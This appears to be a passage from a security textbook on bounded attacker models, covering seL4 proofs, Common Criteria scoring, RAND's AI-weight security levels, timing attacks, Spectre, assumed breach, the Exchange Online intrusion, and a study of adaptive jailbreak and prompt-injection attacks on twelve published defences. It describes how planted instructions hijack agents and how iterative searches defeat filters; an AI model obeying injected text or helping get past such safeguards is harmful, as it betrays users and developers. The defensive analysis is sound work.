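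The central theorem about the seL4 kernel is that its C code can do only what its specification allows. The researchers wrote both in formal logic and had a computer check each step of the proof. The bound covers any program that runs on top of the kernel, whatever inputs it passes to the kernel and in whatever order it makes its calls. As explained on the seL4 website, the theorem implies that the C code has no buffer overflows or memory leaks, whole classes of error that testers elsewhere look for one at a time.

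Further proofs show that a program cannot change data it has no right to change, and that information does not pass between separate groups of programs. Both guarantees depend on the system's configuration. According to seL4's overview of the proofs, isolated components must not have write access to one another, and secrecy holds only between groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. Some properties are available only on certain processors.

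seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which all this holds. The main ones are below, with an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The assembler code is correct (about 340 lines in the ARM version) | A mistake in the code that enters the kernel |
| The hardware behaves as the formal model predicts | A faulty chip, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory |
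| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor reads an out-of-date copy of some data |
| The start-up code works (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave well | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| For secrecy only, the model includes every channel for information | A program learns something from timing |

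The researchers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." The secrecy proof covers leaks through the kernel's stored data but not through timing. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the proof originated, already stated this exclusion when it presented the result, along with the restriction that devices could not write directly to memory.

The researchers argue that an explicit list of assumptions reduces the work of trusting a system, because people can examine a few small things instead of thousands of lines of code. This is true of the 340 lines of assembler, which a careful engineer can read, but much less true of the hardware. The assumption that the processor behaves as the model predicts takes up one line, but a processor has billions of parts, and its maker does not publish everything they do.

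### Scoring an attack in points

Most products are too large for such a proof, and most attackers have limited time and money. Common Criteria (2022), the evaluators' manual for the international standard of that name, estimates how much an attack demands by adding up points for five factors. The table applies them to an invented attack on a new model of prepaid electricity meter, in which the attacker extracts the secret key that protects the tokens.

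| Factor | Range of points | What this attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (a day) to 19 (over six months) | Six weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | An expert in electronics | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (a few insiders only) | A design document that the maker shares in confidence | 3 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) | Three weeks with twenty meters | 4 |
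| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom-made equipment) | Instruments that measure power use, which anyone can buy | 4 |
| Total | | | 24 |

The manual rates attacks of up to 9 points as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and anything above that as beyond high. The meter fails if its maker claims that it resists attackers of high potential, because this attack disproves the claim. If the maker claims resistance only to attackers of moderate potential, the meter passes and the evaluators record the same weakness as "residual".

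Small errors in the estimate can change the verdict. If the attack takes ten weeks instead of six, it scores 27, and the meter passes at the highest grade. The manual warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. It also warns that weaknesses with high separate scores may be easier to exploit in combination, and it excludes weaknesses in the encryption algorithms from the analysis.

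The manual places no restriction on the method of attack, so a meter that passes is supposed to resist every attack below the threshold. Evaluators write down attack scenarios, score each one, and try those they are unsure of. At the lowest grade they search public sources for known weaknesses, and at the highest they work through the design documents systematically. They can show that the attacks they thought of score 24 points or more, but they cannot show that nobody will ever think of one that scores 8.

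Evaluators therefore still claim completeness, but only for easy attacks. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish defence procurement agency, notes that evaluators will typically not even recognise weaknesses that demand a very high attack potential. The narrower claim is more plausible, because a competent evaluator is most likely to spot attacks that need little skill, but it can still be false. Writing a new tariff code onto the old meter's tokens was easy, for example, but the designers missed it.

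### Levels for factories, nuclear plants and AI models

Other schemes describe a type of attacker instead of scoring particular attacks. IEC 62443, an international standard for the systems that control factories and waterworks, has four main security levels. The first covers protection against casual or accidental violations, which a safety engineer would also worry about. The fourth covers protection against attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, specialist knowledge of control systems and strong motivation. Owners divide a plant into zones and set a target level for each.

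The owners of American nuclear power plants must defend them against one officially defined attacker, called the *design basis threat*. The published regulation describes a well-trained armed group, willing to kill and to die, which may attack from several directions, have help from an insider and use vehicle bombs. The details, such as the number of attackers, are secret. A separate rule excuses owners from defending against an attack by an enemy of the United States, so the bound also makes the government responsible for defending against anything beyond it.

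RAND (2024) proposed five security levels for protecting the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions.

| Level | Opponents that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and the company's own staff |
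| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and similar bodies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

To decide what each level requires, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A defence against a method is required from the lowest level whose attackers could use it. For example, eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond the first three classes, so only SL4 and SL5 systems need defences against them.

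RAND does not claim that the list is complete. It assumes that capable states have methods unknown to the experts, and it defines each level only as "likely" to stop the attackers in question or, for SL5, as one that could plausibly be claimed to stop them. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for that level, written for an opponent whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scheme to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can pass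 one on in a short conversation.

All of these levels concern theft. RAND explicitly excludes misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, so a company could protect its weights at SL5 while the model gave dangerous instructions to a paying customer. Resistance to misuse is a different property and needs its own bound.

### Attacks from outside the model

In 1996 Paul Kocher published a way to recover secret keys from widely used encryption methods, including RSA, by measuring how long computations with those keys took. The attack did not require solving the mathematical problems on which those methods rest.

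To decrypt a message with RSA, a computer works through the secret key bit by bit. For every bit it squares a running total, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies the total by the encrypted message. If each operation takes a millisecond, an eight-bit key with four 1s takes 12 milliseconds and one with five 1s takes 13. So someone who measures the total time can work out how many 1s the key contains, but not where they are.

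Kocher found the positions from a second effect: a multiplication takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. The attacker records how long the computer takes to decrypt many messages whose encrypted form he knows. He guesses one bit of the key and works out how long that step would take for each message if the guess were right. The messages with a slow step tend to take longer overall if the guess is right, but not if it is wrong. Then he moves to the next bit. Because he can check each bit separately, he needs about 2,000 such comparisons for a 1,024-bit key instead of 2¹⁰²⁴ guesses.

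The models gave the attacker encrypted messages but not the time a computer took to handle them, and Kocher's attack used that time. The attack stayed well within the models' computing limit, factoring remained as hard as before, and every proof that relied on it remained valid. Kocher described a simple defence, in which the computer multiplies each message by a random number before decrypting and removes the effect afterwards, so the attacker can no longer predict how long each step will take. Even so, many programmers assumed timing differences were too small to matter from a distance, until David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered a key from a web server over a local network in 2003. Common Criteria now lists timing, power use and electromagnetic emissions among the things evaluators should consider.

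Spectre, published in 2018, also used timing, but it exploited the processor's habit of guessing which instructions come next. One version works like this:

1. A program checks that a requested position lies inside a table before reading the entry there. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so the processor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
2. He requests a position far outside the table, where a secret is stored. While the check is still running, the processor reads the secret ahead of time. Suppose it is the number 83.
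3. The program's next instruction uses that number to choose one of 256 blocks of memory, so the processor loads block 83 into its cache, a small and very fast store.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the result, but block 83 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long each of the 256 blocks takes to read. Block 83 is the quickest, so he knows the secret.

The program never returns an entry from outside the table, so a proof that it never will is still true. The seL4 proofs also remained true. They improved on the work of the cryptographers of the early 1990s by explicitly excluding timing. Anyone who read the exclusion knew that timing might leak information, but not that the leak could let one program read another's memory on most of the processors then in use.

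### Computing power and ingenuity

Pavlovic explains why assumptions fail in this way. Every engineer guarantees that a system will work as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. For a bridge, the surroundings are passive, and the conditions stay true for a while. In security, the surroundings include people trying to make the conditions false. Kocher found the missing clock by looking for something that the model did not mention.

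Pavlovic also points out that since Diffie and Hellman, cryptographers have limited the attacker's computing power but not his ingenuity. They tacitly assume that the attacker will find any method of breaking the system that exists within the computing limit, which makes him what Pavlovic calls an "omnipotent programmer". Pavlovic concedes that the continuing success of hackers seems to justify this assumption. But he asks why nobody limits the attacker's cleverness as well, and suggests that a system might gain some security by being hard to understand and by learning about its attackers.

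Bounded attacker models usually limit an attacker's computing power but not his ingenuity, because a defender can estimate what computing power costs but not how clever the next attacker will be. Once an attacker publishes a new method, others can use it without being clever themselves. A security claim that held only against unimaginative attackers would amount to a list of known attacks.

However, the assumption protects the defender less than it appears to. It gives the attacker unlimited ingenuity only in using the messages and operations that the designers included in the model. Kocher's work and Spectre describe attacks that such models left out, because their designers had only ordinary human imagination when drawing them up.

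### Who sets the bound, and how long it lasts

Whoever writes the threat model decides how hard the test will be. Under Common Criteria, the manufacturer often writes the claim that evaluators will test, and it can choose the moderate grade if it expects trouble at the high one. The regulator of American nuclear plants sets the threat that plants must defend against, but it consults the owners, who pay for the defences. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed this process in 2006 and found that the consultation had created the appearance that the regulator changed the threat based on what the industry thought feasible to defend against, rather than on what terrorists might do.

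Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues needed an attacker model for a network of library computers that preserve academic journals, but could not find a ready-made one. In *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, they extrapolated one from then-recent computer worms. Their attacker could use a million hijacked computers for 100 hours, or 100,000 of them for 100 days, and could break 100 well-chosen DES keys. The paper is a good example of stating a bound honestly, because it gives reasons for each number that a reader can dispute.

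A bound on an attacker's computing power becomes outdated as computers improve. Breaking a DES key was difficult in 1999, when volunteers working with a purpose-built machine needed most of a day to break one. But computing power grows fairly predictably, so designers can allow for it by using longer keys. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit cipher has 2⁷² times as many as DES.

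Bounds on human effort can suddenly stop holding. If somebody turns the attack on the electricity meter into a cheap gadget and sells it, a layman can carry it out on his own meter in an evening, with no knowledge of the design. The attack then scores 0 instead of 24. GlobalPlatform (2026), an association that writes standards for secure chips, compares the two scales and shows that the smart-card industry partly allows for this. The smart-card scale scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, so an attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat stands out.

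Better tools can have a similar effect without anyone publishing the attack. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to strengthen attackers who have few resources. Suppose software lets a moderately skilled person do the expert's work on the meter in two weeks. Time falls from 7 points to 2 and expertise from 6 to 3, so the total drops from 24 to 16 and the attack's rating falls to moderate, although the meter has not changed. Any claim that a defence takes an attacker a certain number of hours to defeat therefore needs a date, and someone has to measure it again later. AI developers have also begun to make such claims about jailbreaks.

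Estimates in money have another weakness. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000. That may be what a criminal would pay for it, but a state that already has one can reuse it against another target for very little.

### Completeness claims among the assumptions

A bound can also assume so much that the claim becomes useless. "No outsider can read the customer records, provided that the server has no unknown vulnerabilities" has the right form and is almost certainly true. But to know that the condition is met, somebody would have to find every vulnerability, which bounding the claim was supposed to make unnecessary.

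An assumption that looks reasonable can also contain a hidden claim of completeness. "The attacker sees only the encrypted messages" means that the attacker has no other source of information, and until 1996 it left out what an attacker could learn from how long the cryptographic operations took. In their account of how the seL4 kernel uses memory, the researchers admit that at this one point their computer-checked proof "doesn't force us to be complete", so readers have to trust that they found all the necessary conditions themselves.

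One way to find such claims is to ask how someone would check each assumption. An engineer can inspect the random number source used to generate a key and read 340 lines of assembler, but to check that information has no other way out, they would have to list every way out. A bounded claim that rests on such an assumption is still better than a list of attacks, because its gap is in one stated place, where specialists can concentrate, as they have on timing attacks since Kocher's work on them.

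Schneider advises designers to depend on as few assumptions as possible, because attackers rightly regard them as potential vulnerabilities. But systems that assume less tend to be slower and more complicated, and some tasks are impossible without certain assumptions. Designers may also be unable to defend against an attacker with realistic limits. Rosenthal and colleagues concluded that no affordable test could show whether their library network would withstand the attacker they had described, and that it was unlikely to survive such an attack unharmed. They thought it more reasonable to make the network fail slowly, so that people would have time to intervene.

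## Assumed breach

Failing slowly makes a system safer only if somebody notices the failure in time to act. Assumed breach means designing a system to limit and reveal damage, on the premise that some defence has failed or will fail. The designer does not need a list of every way in, because the analysis starts with an intruder already inside and examines what they can do from there.

### Where the idea came from

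Computer scientists had worked out half of the idea by 1975. Because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they recommended design rules to make flaws rarer and less serious. One of these, which they called *least privilege*, is the security pattern's rule that each part of a system gets only the access its task requires.

Detecting the intruder, the other half of assumed breach, looked less promising at the time. Experts on physical security had suggested that a reliable record of a break-in could sometimes replace stronger protection, since a thief who forces a cabinet leaves damage that its owner will find. Few computer systems relied on this, because an intruder in a computer usually breaks nothing visible and a clever one can erase the record.

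In December 2010, Debora Plunkett ran the National Security Agency directorate that protected the government's most sensitive networks. Soon after WikiLeaks disclosed American diplomatic cables that year, she told a conference, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," Fox News reported. She added that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. According to Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised*, the agency had responded with standardization, constant auditing and sensors.

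Some practitioners were unimpressed. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote the next day that the assumption was hardly a revelation, because good layered security had always allowed for breaches. A writer at Securosis presumed that the strategy would be to divide systems up and plan for recovery, but found the idea of reorganising around it "mind-boggling". Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, put the premise more bluntly in 2012. O'Reilly's *Assume breach* quotes him as saying that anybody who really wants to get in will, and that people should accept it.

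Microsoft, which runs email and computing services for other organisations, made "assume breach" a company policy. John Walton, who managed security for its Office 365 service, told a Sydney conference that organisations needed to "assume breach" because attacks were inevitable (iTnews, *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*). By 2014 Microsoft was describing Assume Breach as the strategy for its cloud services. Microsoft (2019) explains that the company is confident in its defences but assumes that adversaries will get past them, so it arranges controls to compensate when one area fails.

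### Designing for an intruder

Consider again the shop with a web form, a server and a database. Suppose that an attacker has typed a database command into the form and taken control of the server. If the server can read the whole database, he now has every customer's record. A designer who had assumed that this would happen would have taken these steps:

1. Divide the system. The shop keeps the server, the customer database, the payroll and the backups on separate machines, and blocks any connection between them that the business does not need.
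2. Give each part the least access it needs. The server may add an order and look up one customer at a time, but it may not list all customers or delete anything.
3. Check every request. The database checks which program is asking, and from which machine, each time.
4. Record activity, and store the records where the server cannot alter them.
5. Detect. A rule alerts the staff when the server makes more than 100 lookups in an hour.
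6. Contain. The staff disconnect the server and cancel its passwords and keys.
7. Recover. They rebuild the server from a clean copy and restore any altered records from a backup that the intruder could not reach.
8. Test all of this with an exercise in which the attacker starts inside.

The intruder can still do harm despite these steps. If ordinary business uses 50 lookups an hour, he can make another 50 without setting off the rule. But the shop has 100,000 customers, so copying all their records at that rate would take him 2,000 hours, or nearly twelve weeks, and going faster would raise an alert.

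The third step is the core of an approach called *zero trust*. Organisations used to defend mainly the edge of the network, and anyone who had logged in could reach a broad range of resources inside. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, points out that attackers who get past the edge can move from machine to machine unhindered. Home working and cloud services have also left many organisations without one clear edge to defend. NIST traces zero trust to a Defense Department plan called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, an industry group that in 2004 publicised the limits of trusting a request because of where on the network it comes from. John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name.

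In NIST's model, every request goes through a *decision point*, which evaluates it, and an *enforcement point*, which allows or blocks it. The decision depends on how certain the requester's identity is and whether the device is in good order, and may also depend on the time and place. The system may therefore block an unusual request in the afternoon even after a correct login that morning. The reference monitor of 1972 also checked every use of data, but NIST claims less for its model. It assumes that an attacker is present and aims to reduce the uncertainty in each decision, because nobody can eliminate it. NIST expects most organisations to combine zero trust with edge defences. The checkpoint itself becomes an attractive target, and NIST lists subversion of the decision process and stolen credentials among the threats to this design.

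The eighth step differs from the break-in tests of the 1970s, in which teams tested whether they could get in and always succeeded. Microsoft employs full-time red teams, which use real adversaries' methods against its live services, and blue teams, which defend those services. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, writes that the exercises identify gaps in detection and response and give staff practice in recovery and forensics (working out what an intruder did).

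If the red team starts with an employee's password, the company can measure how many hours pass before anyone notices and how many records the team reaches in that time, then compare these figures from year to year. A claim such as "we will notice an intruder within a day" also meets Herley's demand for claims that evidence could refute, since one exercise can prove it false. A good result still applies only to the methods this red team used.

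### How the odds shift, and when they do not

Each extra attempt to break in improves an attacker's chances. Once inside, he may need several steps to reach what he wants, and each extra step gives the defender another chance to notice him. If the defender has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing each step, independently of the others, an intruder who needs ten steps has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of going unnoticed. Dividing the system helps because it lengthens the route. An intruder who needed only two steps would go unnoticed 64 per cent of the time.

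The calculation assumes that an alert stops the intruder at once. If the defender instead needs the time of four intruder steps to respond, an alert at the seventh step or later comes too late to prevent the tenth, and the intruder's chance of success rises to 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. If the harm happens at the third step, the intruder succeeds 51 per cent of the time against an instant response and every time against the slower one.

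The figure of 0.2 also combines two probabilities, that a rule raises an alert and that a person investigates it. If a company records a million actions a day and its rules wrongly flag one in 10,000, staff face 100 false alarms a day. If they have time to investigate only half of all alerts, and a rule flags 40 per cent of an intruder's steps, the defender has only a 0.2 probability of catching each step.

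Independence is the weakest assumption, as it was for the three barriers that an attacker could solve one at a time. If a single blind spot covers all ten steps 30 per cent of the time and none of them otherwise, the intruder's chance of going unnoticed is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107, or about 38 per cent. Adding ten more steps reduces it only to 31 per cent. In the extreme case, where the defender notices either every step or none, ten steps are no better than one, and the intruder goes unnoticed 80 per cent of the time.

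Intruders look for such blind spots. Many companies run dozens of virtual computers on one physical machine, under a program called a hypervisor. According to the security firm Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), standard monitoring software often cannot run on hypervisors. An attacker who controls one can copy a virtual computer's entire disk without logging in to that computer, so the monitoring software on it has nothing to detect.

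### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that the US set up to investigate major incidents. Multiple sources told the Board that the group had ties to the Chinese state.

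Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organisations. Opening a mailbox requires a *token*, a digital pass that Microsoft's identity system issues and signs with a secret key. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys and used it to sign its own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing such keys that year after the manual process contributed to a large outage. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, organisations' mailboxes also accepted tokens signed with it. This gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

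On 15 June analysts at the State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected anomalies in access to the department's mail. The next day a rule they had written, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The analysts had worked out which applications normally opened the department's mail, so they could look for exceptions. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

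The identity check missed the whole operation because the forged tokens passed it at every mailbox. The log was useful because it instead recorded which application was reading the mail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later imitated the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

Few, if any, of the other victims could have noticed the intrusion this way. MailItemsAccessed came only with a premium licence, which the State Department had bought. The Commerce Department had not bought one, and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce data to 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Microsoft could switch on fuller logging for Commerce, but it could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. British investigators spent two days gathering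 victims' devices because Microsoft's initial advice had led them to suspect, wrongly, that the intruders had stolen tokens from the devices.

By the time the State Department raised the alarm, the intruders had been reading mail for at least a month. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft eventually found that the intrusion had affected 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Some of the State Department accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing, which ran from 16 to 21 June. The department confirmed the intrusion on 19 June, during the visit.

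The case counts for and against assumed breach. The intruders might have gone on reading for much longer if the State Department had not kept detailed records and studied them. But the information they had already read could not be made secret again. Microsoft, which had promoted the phrase, also failed to detect the theft of its own key and lacked the records to show how it had happened. It investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know the answer when the Board reported in March 2024.

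The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It recommended several remedies that are ordinary steps in designing for an intruder. If each customer had a separate key, a stolen key would have worked for only one of them, and frequent automatic replacement would have made an old key useless. A database of every token issued would have let Microsoft refuse tokens it had not issued. Each of these measures was already in use at one or more big cloud companies. The Board also recommended that providers give customers records of all access to their data at no extra charge, and keep those records for at least six months.

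### How long intruders go unnoticed

The most recent figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for paying clients, and cover its investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT workers. Intrusions that used the BRICKSTORM malware lasted 393 days on average. The State Department was quick compared with these longer intrusions, since it noticed about a month after the first known access.

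Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. If one of them discovers a BRICKSTORM intrusion after 393 days, it has already deleted the records of how the intrusion began. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that intruders often put this software on devices at the edge of a network, such as the equipment that connects remote staff, where the usual monitoring tools cannot run. Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, recommends keeping logs for longer and monitoring more widely. Mandiant and Google have a commercial interest in both recommendations, although the Board independently reached a similar view about logs.

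The figures are also biased because they include only intrusions that somebody found and then hired Mandiant to investigate. If Plunkett was right that the best adversaries go unnoticed, the longest stays are missing and the true median is higher. Attackers who want money, however, often announce themselves. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker, and the share was 44 per cent in ransomware cases, where criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. A short median may therefore partly reflect attackers who reveal themselves quickly. The proportion of organisations that found the evidence themselves is a better measure of detection, and it rose from 43 to 52 per cent in a year.

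Fast attackers are as much a problem for this approach as patient ones. One criminal group often breaks in and passes the access on to another, which does the damage. Mandiant puts the median time between the break-in and the handover at 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The second group still has work to do once it has access, but staff can no longer leave a minor infection until tomorrow.

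Attackers have adapted to recovery too. Mandiant describes ransomware groups that seek out and delete backups and take over the systems controlling who may log in, so that the owner must pay or rebuild from nothing. Unlike a disk failure, these groups can destroy a backup that opens with the same password as the main system. Mandiant therefore advises keeping some copies offline or in a form that nobody can alter.

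### Whether the phrase excuses weak prevention

A manager who believes that intruders will get in anyway can easily justify spending less on keeping them out, and a company that has suffered a preventable break-in can present it as inevitable. This is easier because the terms are vague. The security company Tripwire complains that people use "Assume Breach" and "Zero Trust" as buzzwords and that certain vendors have attached them to their own products.

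Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* argues that organisations should keep doing everything they already do to prevent breaches, because prevention is necessary but not enough. Kutscher's figures support the claim that it is not enough. He estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a vulnerability, on average, seven days before its patch was released, so even an organisation that installs every patch immediately will be exposed for a time.

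Assumed breach is a reason to add defences behind the first one, but it doesn't justify weakening the first. If ten intruders a year get in and 11 per cent go unnoticed, the owner misses about one. If neglecting the first defence lets in a hundred, the owner misses eleven, and the 11 per cent will probably rise because staff have ten times as many genuine alerts to investigate.

The Exchange Online case shows that a company can sincerely adopt the policy and still neglect prevention. Microsoft had stopped replacing old keys, which is routine maintenance. The case does not show that the phrase made Microsoft careless, and the Board does not suggest that it did. To judge whether a company uses the phrase as an excuse, outsiders can ask what the company assumes has failed, what an intruder could reach from there, and when it last ran an exercise to check.

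### When the first failure is already the loss

Assumed breach works only if the first failure is not itself the unacceptable loss. The intruder must still have further steps to take, and the defender must be able to see at least some of them and respond before the intruder finishes. Whether this is possible depends on the kind of harm as well as on the design.

| What the intruder does | What the defender can still do |
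|---|---|
| Steals a password | Cancel it |
| Alters or locks up files | Restore them from a backup he could not reach |
| Reads plans for a negotiation | Change the plans, if there is time |
| Copies customers' medical records | Warn the customers |
| Copies the weights of an AI model | Very little, because he can run his copy anywhere |

In the last two rows, noticing the theft does not reverse it. Noticing an attack can still help while the intruder is on his way to the data, so the protection has to come from the steps before the copying starts. The same condition applies to developers who confine and monitor an AI agent.

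When a single failure would cause the loss, a designer can sometimes add another step that must also fail first. Banks do this with safe-deposit boxes that need two keys held by different people. The State Department could not have made its emails unreadable to somebody with a valid token, but any organisation can reduce what one token reveals by deleting old messages or moving them to a separate archive with its own login. Sometimes no such step is possible, for example because a single command would release a dangerous substance. The designer then has to return to prevention and make the part that carries out the command small enough for the kind of bounded claim that researchers proved for seL4.

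## AI hazards that come from users

If a chatbot explains to a customer how to make a weapon, the developer can cancel the account but cannot take back the explanation, so the first failure may already be the loss. Other hazards from users are more like winch accidents.

Three groups of people are involved:

- Some users want the model to help them cause harm, and use jailbreaks to get past its refusals.
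- Some third parties plant instructions in a web page, an email or a document and wait for somebody else's AI agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages, to read them. This is prompt injection, and its usual victim is the agent's own user.
- Many users intend no harm at all, but believe a false answer, misread a true one, or get hurt by an answer that would be harmless to most people.

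People who write jailbreaks or plant instructions for a model to follow search for whatever the developer missed. Someone asking how many painkillers are safe usually isn't looking for such gaps, so a test that is useful for questions like that may show very little about jailbreaks.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Developers often test a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injection with a static test, a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to the defence. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose some attacks, score how the defended model responds, select the most promising, and use them to propose better ones. They ran the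 loop in four ways:

- *Gradient methods* use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would bring it closer to the forbidden response. The researchers found these unreliable and used them on only one defence.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking model. It tries an attack, sees the response and a score, and tries again for five rounds, and training then adjusts it towards whatever scored well.
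- *Search* uses a language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts, generation after generation, for up to 800 queries.
- *Human red-teaming* was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
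| RPO | Adds a protective instruction that a computer has optimised | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Put a separate filter in front of or behind the model | Above 90% |
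| PIGuard | Puts a separate filter in front of the model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, the second time with a dummy request, and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. These are the most striking figures, and the results vary with the model behind the defence. The static attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time against Spotlighting with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search succeeded only 47 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

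The GPT-5 Mini results show most clearly how static tests can mislead. The static attack never succeeded against the model, with or without added defences, but the adaptive search succeeded in 47 to 81 per cent of cases. A developer who ran only the static test would have recorded a perfect score for a model that an adaptive attacker could defeat about half the time or more.

The researchers noticed no strategy in the search's attacks that was absent from the literature or the internet. So even with a complete list of attack strategies, the defences would still have failed, because each strategy can be worded in countless ways and the fixed collection contained only a few of those wordings.

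The human participants did better still, defeating all 40 challenges in the competition without being told which defences were in place. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the humans, since many of them attacked each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent.

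Some defences also made the system worse at its job. In a standard set of office tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent without a defence and 39 per cent behind the Protect AI filter. Stacking filters did not solve the problem. The search had access to each filter's confidence score, the sort of feedback that lets an attacker get past barriers one at a time.

Newer models show a milder version of the same pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from adaptive attacks, and the strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11 to 12 per cent of requests. That is far below the 2025 rates, though the two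 studies used different models, requests and budgets.

### Whether a defence works and how much it costs to break

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and they say they did not set out to study how hard each defence is to break. They defend this as normal practice in security. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary machines can break within a day does not offer the kind of protection that a long encryption key does.

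This is enough to refute a claim that attacks on a defence almost never succeed, but not a claim that a skilled person needs 40 hours to break the defence. The second claim puts a bound on effort, so testing it requires measuring that effort.

The study gives some evidence of how much effort an attack takes. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defence. At ten seconds a query, even 110 queries take less than twenty minutes. But these medians exclude the scenarios where the search failed, and none of the 12 defences suspended an account after a run of suspicious requests, as a commercial service might.

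### From red-team hours to a safety case

The simplest argument that nobody can misuse a model is that it lacks the necessary capabilities. For example, a model that knows nothing useful about weapons cannot help anyone build one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes this *inability* safety case from one that relies on safeguards, which developers need once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through a safeguards case for an imaginary developer. The attackers in their example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, each of whom spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

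The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would ask.
2. A paid red team, whose members know about the safeguards and are more skilled than the novices, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and in how much time.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, so that the main team can work without interruption.
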